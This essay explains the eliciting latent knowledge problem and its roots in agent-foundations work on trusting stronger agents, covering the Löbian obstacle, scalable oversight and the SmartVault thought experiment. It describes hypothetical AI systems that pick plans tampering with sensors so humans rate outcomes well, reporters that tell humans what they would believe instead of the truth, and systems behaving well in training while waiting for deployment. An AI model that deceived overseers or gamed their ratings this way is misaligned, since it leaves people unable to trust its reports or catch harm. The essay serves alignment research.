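# Eliciting latent knowledge and the gap between formal and experimental work on trusting stronger AI

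## Two traditions of asking whether to trust a stronger AI

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts its trainers cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and first described it in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. ELK is a special case of an older worry that AI systems may come to do things people cannot check, and that people will then need another reason to trust them.

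Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and when one can trust another. Its researchers approached this worry through logic and idealised reasoners. Machine learning researchers started from the neural networks they were already training and asked how people could keep supervising them. ELK's question came largely from agent foundations, but it concerns the kind of neural networks that machine learning researchers train.

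### Robust delegation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the central organisation in agent foundations. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed MIRI's work in 2016, the institute turned to technical research in 2013. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant, surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant call one cluster of these obstacles robust delegation, the problem of handing a task to an agent more capable than oneself and having good reason to trust the result.

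The first agent starts with all the control because it decides exactly what its successor will be, but the successor ends up with all the control because it is much more intelligent. The first agent might be a person building an AI system, an AI system building a smarter one, or an agent wondering whether it can rely on its own future self. Demski and Garrabrant treat these cases as one problem, because an agent that is part of the world has no special access to its future self. They also give an example that doesn't involve AI, royal succession.

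The problem is hard because an agent may not understand its own goals well enough to write them down, and it cannot supervise every step, since the point of delegating is to avoid doing the work. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018), the web version of the same material, illustrates the problem from the stronger party's side with the example of trying to help a toddler get what it wants. The toddler's picture of the world may make no sense to the helper, and cleverly phrased questions can make the toddler seem to want almost anything. A human supervising a far more capable AI would be in the toddler's position.

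The weaker agent may also describe its goals in terms that the stronger one does not use. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda, imagine scoring a system by how much diamond exists after it has acted. The goal refers to atoms, but the system's model of the world may be a computer program in which nothing is labelled "atom". Ontology identification is their name for the problem of finding the parts of the model that correspond to the concepts in the goal. ARC later made this problem central to ELK.

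### An agent that tries to prove its successor safe

As an example of the formal style, suppose an agent A reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic, and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build a successor, B, which has more computing power and follows the same rule for acting.

A cannot decide whether to trust B by working out everything B would do. If it could, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, B would be no smarter than A. A has to reason in general terms about an agent whose particular moves it cannot foresee, which MIRI's researchers call Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Drivers do something similar when they plan a route to a new city and trust themselves to handle the steering later. The natural general argument is that B acts only on proofs in T, and whatever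 T proves is true, so whatever B does is safe.

Write $\Box P$ for "T proves P". A's argument requires T to prove, for each action $a$, that

$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \to \text{Safe}(a).$$

This looks harmless, since it states only that a proof of safety can be relied on. But by Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any P for which T proves $\Box P \to P$ is a P that T proves outright:

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

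So if A can prove the sentence it needs for every action, T also proves that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones, and such a proof is no longer evidence of safety. If T is sound, A can never complete the argument, so it must refuse to build B, even though B follows the same rule as A.

This is the Löbian obstacle, and the obvious ways around it have drawbacks. One is to give A an extra axiom stating that T is reliable. A can then approve a B that reasons in T, but B lacks the extra axiom and cannot approve a successor like itself, so each generation must reason in a weaker system than the last. Another is to let agents trust their future selves without proof. Such agents tend to be consistent, but they can put off a task forever because they are always sure that they will do it later. In 2018 MIRI described the positive results so far as covering only limited kinds of decision-maker,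 such as agents that aim only for a good-enough outcome.

Nobody at MIRI planned to build A or B. Soares wrote in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not run on logic. He used logic because it is mathematicians' main tool for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7", which one reasoner needs when it thinks about another. The 2014 agenda compares the work to the early theory of chess. Searching the full tree of moves is infeasible, but before someone described the game as a tree, nobody could explain why a practical shortcut should work.

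### Supervision by rating

Machine-learning researchers came to the same worry through a method that already worked. People rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and the first is trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. Nobody has to write down the goal, which removes one difficulty in robust delegation, at least for goals people can recognise when they are met.

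Training on human ratings depends on how well the raters can judge the output. Someone who rates summaries of a long report without reading the report will favor summaries that read well, so training will produce more of those, whether or not they are accurate. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising a model on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner, on the assumption that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it up among copies of the current model, and the next model learns to give the combined answer directly. Weak-to-strong training, a later, related method, uses a weaker model's labels to train a stronger one.

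Demski and Garrabrant included a version of this in their list of robust-delegation problems, calling it "informed oversight". MIRI's 2018 text also considers Christiano's amplification proposal as a possible way to keep the small agent in charge as its abilities grow. The text's objection is that a person splitting up questions must know how to do so without starting a harmful process among the pieces. For instance, if the person asks the copies to search by brute force for any plan that scores well, they may find one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. This specific technical objection to a machine-learning method came from within agent foundations.

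### What each side doubts in the other

Agent-foundations researchers study idealised agents, often with unlimited computing power, and count proving a theorem as success. Soares describes the exercise as designing a safe system in theory, given a computer the size of Jupiter, and noticing what still goes wrong. Machine-learning researchers study existing networks and judge success by measured performance, usually on examples held back from training.

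Soares and Fallenstein use a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell to explain why measurement does not satisfy them. A genetic algorithm, which breeds designs by trial and selection, was used to design an electronic oscillator. It produced a circuit that used tracks on the motherboard as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have found that solution. They conclude that even extensive testing is insufficient when the stakes are high, and that designers also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well in situations that were not tested. *Robust Delegation* adds a harder case, in which a system behaves as intended throughout training because it is waiting for deployment.

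Doubts in the other direction are documented in unusual detail because Open Philanthropy paid people to write them down. For its 2016 review, it asked its technical advisers, including Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and eight outside academics to assess five recent MIRI results. The advisers generally did not believe that solving the agent-foundations problems would be crucial to reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, which uses large neural networks. Ten years later, the most capable systems are deep networks, so that scenario deserves more weight now than it did then.

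The grant-maker compared the whole reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. That verdict is weaker evidence about robust delegation than about the rest of the agenda, because four of the five results concerned a different topic, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A reviewer singled out the fifth, the only one about systems that reason about themselves, as technically impressive. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers with so little time would be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress.

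One adviser argued that the Löbian obstacle probably disappears for a reasoner that works with probabilities and judges its own reliability from evidence, as people do. Another expected real agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only when it helps. Soares agreed with most of the first argument, noting that people more or less trust themselves without paradox. He objected to the second, arguing that a shortcut that approximates an unworkable method will probably not work either, and that the self-reference behind Löb's theorem also arises outside logic.

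The advisers seem right about the theorem. An agent content to be 99% sure of its successor, based on a track record, doesn't need the proof that Löb's theorem rules out. But a track record consists of cases where somebody could check the result, so it gives much less support in cases nobody can check. Those cases motivated both robust delegation and scalable oversight.

Soares attributed the remaining disagreement to two questions: how hard it is to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI arrives first. No theorem or benchmark of the time could have settled either question.

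### Bayes nets, activations, probes and the worst case

Work on ELK uses tools from both traditions. A Bayes net is a diagram of what depends on what, with probabilities attached. For example, a net might have arrows from "fire" and "burnt toast" to "smoke alarm". Suppose fire has a 1% chance and burnt toast a 10% chance, the two are independent, and the alarm sounds whenever either occurs. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a fire rises from 1% to about 9%. If you then see that the toast is burnt, it falls back to 1%. Theorists like Bayes nets as a stand-in for a mind because each belief has its own place in the diagram. Christiano and colleagues imagine a model that reasons this way, while granting that a real one would be far messier.

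A neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, have no such labels. Given the sentence "Paris is in France", a network might produce 4,000 numbers at a middle layer, none of them marked as standing for France or for truth.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect some property. To build one for truth, they might run 10,000 simple sentences through the network, half of them true, and record 4,000 activation values for each. The probe multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "true" if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the answers match the labels, and researchers then test the probe on new sentences to see whether it learned anything general. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about truth in a form the probe can use.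 It does not establish that the network uses that information, or that the probe is detecting truth rather than something that usually accompanies it.

The last idea is the worst-case standard, under which a method fails if one coherent scenario defeats it, however unlikely that scenario is. Christiano and colleagues adopt this standard, while most machine-learning experiments report typical performance. Sorting a list shows the difference. One common method takes the first item, divides the rest into smaller and larger, and repeats the process on each part. It needs about 11,000 comparisons on average for 1,000 items in random order, but 499,500 if the items are already in order. Someone sorting shuffled lists can ignore the second number, unless an opponent chooses the lists.

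### Four signs that two communities have come closer

**They work on the same stated problem.** This requires more than a shared worry. Robust delegation and scalable oversight both concern a weaker party relying on a stronger one, but nobody could learn how to rate a long summary from a theorem about agents that trust their successors. The problem has to be stated specifically enough that both sides would agree on what counts as an attempt to solve it.

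The two traditions connect when results from one change the work of the other, not when their papers only cite each other in an introduction. For example, an experimenter might drop a method because of a theorist's counterexample, or a theorist might give up an assumption because of a measurement.

The two communities already shared people and funding before ELK. Christiano wrote papers with MIRI researchers and, by Open Philanthropy's account, was the most optimistic of its advisers about their work. When MIRI (2016) announced a grant from Open Philanthropy, it noted that four of the funder's technical advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out a machine-learning agenda. The grant was $500,000, less than the $1.5 million a year the funder had considered, and Open Philanthropy (2017) followed it with $3.75 million over three years. The communities still disagreed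 deeply about the research, so the overlap alone proves little about how close they were.

**They agree on what would count as a solution.** This is the hardest of the four to meet. In 2016, Soares and the reviewers agreed on most of the facts about the Löbian obstacle but could not agree on whether removing it would make any real system safer.

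## The 2021 problem statement: getting a predictor to report what it knows

Christiano and colleagues pose the problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators (devices that can act on the room). The owner can watch the camera but cannot control the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them.

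### How the vault goes wrong

The core of the system is a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge how good the forecast videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches many action sequences and picks the one whose forecast this model rates highest. Some plans are simple enough for people to follow, but for the rest they can judge only the forecast.

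This works as long as a good-looking video means a safe diamond. But the search rates a plan that stops the thief no higher than one that lets the thief take the diamond but leaves the camera showing one. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. If people rate the resulting video as good, training favours plans that help thieves do this, and the AI may find such a plan without any thief suggesting it.

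The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth doing, but that it might fail against sophisticated plans, and they dislike the idea of people continually adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. Sending someone to look in person only adds another sensor, since in the worst case the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report. The owner could also do without such an AI, but if this kind of planning proves very effective, somebody will probably use it.

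The 2021 report's preferred approach is to use what the predictor has already worked out. To predict correctly that the video will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. The report therefore adds a reporter, a second output that shares all the predictor's computation about what is happening but answers questions in words instead of producing a video. An evaluator who asks "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and gets the answer "No" can reject the plan without understanding the tampering.

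The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can tell what happened from the video and the actions, and can easily spot any tampering it attempts. They write down the answers, and the reporter learns to match them. The hope is that the reporter will still answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

### Two reporters that agree in training

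To test the hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person who labels the cases each reason with a Bayes net, possibly with different nodes. The person might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

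A direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into the person's. Here it would search the points in space for the diamond, set the person's location node to match, and answer from that node. A human simulator takes only the two videos and the action sequence from the predictor, works out what the person would conclude from them, and answers with that.

In symbols, let $z$ be the state of the world according to the predictor's nodes, and let $v$ be everything a person would get to see: the video so far, the actions and the forecast video. Let $f$ be the function that turns the predictor's nodes into the person's, and let $q$ be a yes-or-no question about the person's nodes $h$. Then the two reporters compute

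$$\text{direct translator: } q(f(z)) \qquad\qquad \text{human simulator: } P_{\text{human}}\big(q(h) \mid v\big).$$

If the predictor is unsure about $z$, the translator averages over the possibilities. The human simulator's answer depends on $z$ only through $v$, so tampering that a person would not notice in $v$ cannot change the answer, even if the predictor represents it clearly.

An example with invented numbers shows why training may not distinguish the two. Suppose people label 10,000 easy cases without a mistake. The system later considers 1,000 plans that nobody can follow, and 20 of them hide tampering that the predictor has worked out. Now suppose instead that 0.5% of the original labels were wrong because the evidence misled the labellers.

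| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 training cases, all labels right | 0 marked wrong | 0 marked wrong |
| 1,000 later plans, 20 with hidden tampering | flags 20 | flags 0 |
| 10,000 training cases, 50 labels wrong | 50 marked wrong | 0 marked wrong |

On the later plans the human simulator is still right 98% of the time, but the search favours plans whose videos look good. If the best honest defence leaves a diamond on screen 95% of the time and tampering does so 99.9% of the time, the search will choose one of the 20 plans that tamper, where the human simulator is wrong.

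With perfect labels, the two reporters fit the data equally well, and which one training produces depends on the kinds of solution it favours. With misleading labels, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces the labellers' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues note that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had treated these mistakes as the main obstacle for sufficiently powerful AI. They treat the mistakes as secondary because the tie is a problem even with perfect labels. They also argue that a method which favoured the direct translator on perfect data would tolerate a few errors.

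The tolerable error rate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is safe, since the data will then probably contain no errors. The 0.5% in the illustration is more than fifty times too high. To reduce errors, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, and training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people abstain in doubtful cases. They also suggest finding the few examples that pull training towards the human simulator and relabelling them more carefully. This order is sensible for work on paper, but anyone training a real reporter would face the tie and the errors at the same time.

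### What a solution must do

The formal problem starts from what Christiano and colleagues call the unaligned benchmark, the model a developer would train without any concern for honesty. It has an architecture $M_\theta$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that training tries to make small. A solution to ELK supplies a modified model that does the same job and also answers questions in natural language, along with a way to train it that uses a similar amount of computation. The trained model has to meet three conditions:

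1. It runs in similar time to the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is similar to the benchmark's.
3. When someone asks it a question $Q$, it gives an answer $A$ that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer $A'$.

The limits on time and loss exist because developers compete. If honesty made a system much slower or less capable, they would be tempted to go back to the benchmark.

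The reporter's answers only have to match what the predictor believes, even if the predictor is wrong. If a thief fools both the predictor and the owner, the reporter can answer that the diamond is safe and still meet this condition.

Christiano and colleagues say that the problem statement carries over almost word for word from the camera example to any model that has gained some useful knowledge through gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a large language model asked what happens if you break a mirror may answer that you get seven years of bad luck, because texts often continue that way. The same model might well call this a superstition if someone asked it directly.

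### When a model counts as knowing

The third condition depends on the word "know", which Christiano and colleagues do not define formally. They describe features that together strongly suggest a model knew the better answer. The question must be clearly about something in the world, $Z$, and the two answers must be very different. $Z$ must have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model must understand how people use the relevant words.

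The other features concern $Z$'s role in the model. A good forecast must depend on $Z$. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track $Z$, and this tracking must be part of why the loss is low. Finally, in the case at hand, the model's output must perform much better in the real world than it would have if the wrong answer had been right.

These requirements rule out facts that a model merely contains. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a screen will show an encrypted message. Someone with enough computing power might be able to recover the original text from the predictor's state, but that text does not help forecast the screen, so the predictor does not know it in the relevant sense.

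The criteria fit some questions about the vault better than others. Suppose an intruder freezes the camera picture and then takes the diamond. The predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on screen, and the forecast would have been wrong if nobody had frozen the picture, so the criteria are met for the question "Did someone tamper with the camera?" They are not all met for "Is the diamond still there?", because a frozen picture shows a diamond whether or not the real one has gone. A predictor could know that the picture was frozen and have no idea where the diamond was. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that every criterion is necessary, and the answer about tampering is enough to reject the plan. Still, the example weakens the intuition that an accurate predictor must know what became of the diamond.

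They leave the definition of knowledge open for a practical reason. In the failures they had found, nobody could seriously doubt that the model knew better. A human simulator, for example, gets simple questions wrong however well the predictor understands the world. They expected research to have made a lot of progress by the time people were arguing about whether a model "really knew" something. Until someone solves the problem, human judgment has to settle what a model knows, which they admit is unsatisfying.

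One worry about leaving knowledge undefined is that a method's defender could always deny that the model knew. That is not very convincing for a human simulator, where the case is clear. The bigger difficulty is that clear cases are enough to reject a method but not to accept one. Accepting a method means claiming that the model reports everything it knows, even in borderline cases, and that requires some idea of what counts as knowledge. Experimenters meet this difficulty earlier. If a reporter misses 8 of 100 hidden facts, the experimenters have to decide whether the model lacked those facts or failed to report them. Leaving knowledge undefined therefore suits theorists who are eliminating proposals better than experimenters who are trying to measure success. Researchers did later propose formal definitions of honesty.

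### Ontology identification and its precursors

The direct translator depends on $f$, and Christiano and colleagues say they cannot specify in general what $f$ should be or why it should exist. Their intuition is that both nets make good predictions because both correspond to reality, so $f$ should map the predictor's net to reality and then to the person's net. They use the term "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the model reasons by inference in an unfamiliar net and the main difficulty is finding this correspondence. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty.

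In some worlds $f$ is easy to describe. Christiano and colleagues work through one based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. If someone asks whether that object is at a given place and time, the direct translator adds up the probability of every history in which the matching pattern of cells appears there. The human simulator reduces the predictor's histories to block counts and computes what a person would infer from them.

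In the Game of Life, $f$ maps objects to patterns of cells. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, where no mapping this tidy exists. They think an AI is unlikely to simply reason about atoms where people reason about solid objects, and they point out that people recognise some of the computations inside large language models but do not recognise many others.

MIRI's diamond example also appears in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which describes the problem of writing a program with unlimited computing power that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example uses diamond because it has a crisp definition (carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms), which avoids the difficulty of describing human values.

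Christiano and colleagues know of no written treatment of ontology identification earlier than de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the motion of atoms. If the agent moves to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. He calls this an ontological crisis.

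De Blanc proposed to translate the goal by finding the closest match between the two models. For each action, let the matrix $T_0$ describe how states change in the old model and $T_1$ how they change in the new one, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ describe what the agent senses in each state. He looked for a translation $\varphi$ from new states to old ones, and a translation $\psi$ back, such that

$$T_1 \approx \psi\, T_0\, \varphi \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\, \varphi,$$

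and the same with the models swapped. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts.

He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five places. In the best of ten runs, a simple search matched each end of the old model to the same end of the new one and split the new middle place about equally between the old model's two middle places. The goal carried over as one would expect, to the right end of the longer corridor.

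Christiano and colleagues point out that de Blanc's criterion fails if someone alters the sensors so that state X looks like state Y. The best-scoring translation then maps X to Y, because that reproduces exactly what the old model would predict. Suppose someone blocks the middle of the corridor with a panel painted to look like the right end. The four-place model has no state for standing in front of a painted panel. Its closest match is "right end", so the agent counts its goal as achieved. The criterion favours the human simulator in this case. De Blanc had not claimed a general solution and described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, but better algorithms would not have fixed this problem.

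John Wentworth described a related difficulty with learning human preferences in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines an AI that learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country the pictures barely cover. The person ranks this world about equal to one without the genocide, although they would much prefer the second. People care about what actually happens, including what they will never observe, so rankings based on what they see can misrepresent their preferences. Christiano and colleagues consider this problem essentially equivalent to ontology identification.

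*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) later gave a precise definition of a correct translation between two models' ontologies in a simplified setting. It defines an ontology as a function that describes each possible course of events by a list of numbers, $\widehat{\lambda}$ for one model and $\lambda$ for the other. A linear ontology translation is a linear map $\Psi$ with $\Psi \circ \widehat{\lambda} = \lambda$, so it must turn the first list into the second for every course of events, including those nobody can label. Training a reporter to find such a map from easy cases is still the problem ELK poses.

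### Keeping the questions narrow

Christiano and colleagues work on narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knew the facts. The model does not have to explain new concepts.

In one example from the problem statement, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, even if nothing in its own model stayed the same over that minute. The person thinks the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05 because it is the same chair. If someone had swapped it for a carefully chosen lookalike, it would be plainly wrong to answer that it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If someone had replaced it piece by piece, people could argue about whether it was the same chair, but it would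 be wrong to say that nothing had happened.

In a harder example, people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while an AI knows it comes from viruses. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern the people are talking about. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy here, and they would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a serious counterexample to a method.

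In both examples, the important question is what causes the observations. When a video shows people living normal lives, the usual explanation is that the people are safe and the camera works. The same video could come from a camera pointed at a film, from actors, or from people whose neurons someone else controls. A narrow reporter has to distinguish the usual explanation from these alternatives, but it does not have to describe how the deception works.

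A narrow reporter can also leave out a good deal. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence him to say "7" when someone asks for a random number. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the explanation, because people had no better account of his choice. But if a machine had replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts and made him say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, it would be false to say that he had learned the answer at school. A narrow reporter would therefore give no warning of a threat that people have no concepts for, if the threat left their ordinary explanations true.

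### What ELK keeps from delegation research

Christiano and colleagues write that readers who find ELK important should give significant credit to researchers at MIRI, who were interested in ontology identification long before they were. They considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification", but after talking to other alignment researchers, including some at MIRI, they decided that the focus had changed enough to justify a new name. They also wanted a name that would mean more to machine-learning researchers.

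As in robust delegation, ELK involves a weaker party that has to rely on a stronger one, and the two describe the world in different terms. Earlier researchers asked how an agent's goal should survive as the agent learns, and often wanted a translation that would hold up in very unfamiliar situations. Christiano and colleagues study a predictor trained by gradient descent and ask only plain questions about it. They describe the move from a learning agent to a trained predictor as mostly a difference in framing.

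This description slightly understates the ELK problem. Arbital's diamond maximiser may use unlimited computing power, whereas a solution to ELK has to run about as fast as an ordinary model and perform the original task about as well. These limits also give machine-learning researchers something to measure.

The new problem also leaves out most of what agent-foundations researchers studied. Christiano and colleagues list decision theory, the nature of agency, corrigibility (whether an AI accepts correction from people) and the complexity of human values among the subjects they do not address. They ask about the diamond and the camera, and avoid asking what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying. The Löbian obstacle does not arise either, because a person asks about one plan at a time and decides whether to go ahead, so nobody has to prove that a successor's future reasoning is safe.

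They do not claim that these subjects are unimportant, and they expect some of them to return, but they argue that it is hard to say what a solution should look like without a concrete situation that calls for one.

### A chain of trusted people

Plain answers are not enough for an AI to choose a plan. A plan may have consequences that nobody alive can judge, and "How good are the consequences?" is far outside narrow elicitation. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way around this in an appendix on indirect normativity, the idea of defining an AI's goal by what people would eventually conclude instead of writing the goal down.

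Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock its owner's door. Each choice leads to a possible future containing a version of the owner tomorrow. Today's owner uses the reporter to ask whether these people are who they appear to be, whether they have eaten and whether anyone has harmed them. The owner then picks the version they would most trust to decide for them, or someone else they think is wiser. The AI predicts whom that delegate would choose from the same possible futures, and repeats this step many times. It then chooses the action whose result it predicts the last delegate would like most.

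Each person in the chain only has to judge what is happening to someone much like themselves a day or so later, and plain facts may be enough for that. Later people in the chain have had time to learn more and can form opinions about the distant future. Christiano and colleagues think the AI could mostly keep people safe and build up resources on their behalf until they decide what they want, so it would not need to predict those opinions in detail. This assumes that keeping people safe does not seriously interfere with acquiring resources, and that people are content for AI systems to wait in this way.

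*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the question of where information about human values could come from if a reporter learns only from answers to objective questions. In the chain, the people who choose between delegates provide that information, and the reporter only supplies facts. The question remains open if the same training is meant to teach a reporter to answer questions about what is good.

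The chain also resembles the agents in MIRI's formal work that trust their future selves without proof and can put off a task forever. It avoids the simplest form of this problem because the AI predicts the sequence of delegates now instead of waiting for it to happen. In a fuller version, each delegate both chooses a successor and judges what is happening in the world.

Small mistakes could still build up from one delegate to the next. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life has the same weakness, since people's choices always shape who they will be tomorrow. The comparison is fair as long as nobody is steering the process. They also describe someone who watches a ten-second advertisement a brilliant marketer designed to promote paperclips, and decides five years later to devote their life to making them. A narrow reporter could not identify anything that went wrong in this case.

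To deal with this, they propose comparing many possible versions of the person, each of whom watched different advertisements that would have seemed equally acceptable beforehand. Nearly all of them would dislike the paperclip future, so the AI should give little weight to the one who likes it. They also point out that averaging can fail. If most mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, an average over possible atmospheres would give most weight to the judgments of people who had gone mad. The AI should therefore also favour, by default, the conditions people are adapted to.

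All of these comparisons require the AI to say what would have happened under other circumstances, including if a rival had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues had set aside several subjects, including counterfactuals and decision theory. They think it fairly plausible that counterfactuals would remain an open problem even after someone solved narrow ELK, and they do not know whether their version of the problem would depend on the same philosophical questions as earlier work.

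## Proposals and counterexamples: the worst-case research game and the prize contest

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution to ELK by playing a game on paper, without having to train a model. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a situation in which that training would produce a reporter that gives false answers.

The comparison of the two reporters in the SmartVault was one round of this game. The builder proposed training on easy cases. The breaker responded with a test case where the predictor and the person reason with different Bayes nets. The builder then described the reporter they hoped to get in that case (the direct translator), and the breaker described a bad reporter that training might find instead (the human simulator).

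The builder can still object that the scenario is implausible, ask for more detail to look for a contradiction, or argue that training would find the intended reporter. If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another strategy, but can often revise the intended reporter first, for instance by borrowing a trick from the bad one.

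Christiano and colleagues hope the game will end with either a strategy that nobody can break, which would then be ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy and makes people doubt that ELK is possible.

### What the breaker has to show

To win a round, the breaker must argue that the model gave a plainly wrong answer to a question it understood, and that it knew the correct answer by the criteria already described. The case must be clear, such as a thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake, rather than borderline, such as a thief replacing it atom by atom with new carbon over many years.

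A strategy must work even in unlikely scenarios. For example, it must not fail if the predictor works exactly like a Bayes net, because such a predictor would be logically consistent and physically possible. Christiano and colleagues do exclude some possibilities. They ignore a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect ordinary regularization to remove it.

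The players rarely specify anything in full. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies with one test case, and the builder adds detail only if the breaker has difficulty doing so. Either player must be able to give more detail when asked, much as a mathematician can leave a proof informal if they could formalise it. Christiano and colleagues give the most detail in their Game of Life example, which includes short programs for the predictor, the person and both reporters.

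### The case for the worst case

Christiano and colleagues worry that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon after systems pass that level, leaving too little time to find another. Any method that relies on people outsmarting the system has this weakness. Researchers may also get no clear warning until the danger is close, because today's models are too weak to show the problem. A method that works no matter how far developers scale up their models or what the models learn would remove this worry.

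They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, because researchers can use greatly simplified examples and do not have to wait for experimental results. Many machine-learning researchers had told them that theoretical work on alignment lacks good feedback and is only loosely connected to real risks. They partly agree, and suspect that many questions in alignment theory will turn out to be badly posed. But they argue that their game gives strong enough feedback for real progress, because players can make each strategy and counterexample precise and treat it as a failure when they cannot. They also claim that they can check many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one for an experiment.

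### Three ways to get better labels

Training on easy cases fails because every label records only what a person concluded from the video and the actions. A builder might therefore look for labels that contain more information.

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the observers, and then label the results. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that they were exploited, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so the data now favour the translator.

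The breaker replies with a reporter that has the same concepts as the observer but reasons better. This reporter checks for all 100 flaws and finds number 9. It is mistaken only when the predictor has missed the trick, and the translator is also mistaken then, so the two reporters tie again. Later, the AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that people do not know. This flaw is not one of the 100, so the reporter answers that nothing is wrong.

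The builder might respond by using AI assistants to speed up science and so improve people's understanding. Debate and iterated amplification are two proposals for training assistants to do this safely. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that these methods work as well as anyone could hope. Christiano had already looked for obstacles to the methods, and he thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if they worked that well.

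The breaker's counterexample is a case where gradient descent learns something with less computation than people need to understand it. Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the predictions, whereas scientists add only ideas that people can follow, and there is no obvious reason why both should need the same computation to gain the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful successor might take far less computation than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK is allowed only slightly more computation than ordinary training, so the assistants may reach that limit before people understand everything the predictor has learned. Training could then produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed person possible within the limit.

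The builder's remaining option is to skip the teaching and have people adopt the best Bayes net that can be found. This proposal is called imitative generalization. A model learns how people, with AI help, would make predictions after any given change to their picture of the world. A search then finds the change that leads to the best predictions, penalizing changes that people consider improbable. The builder hopes the result will add facts about transistors without changing what "diamond" and "robber" mean.

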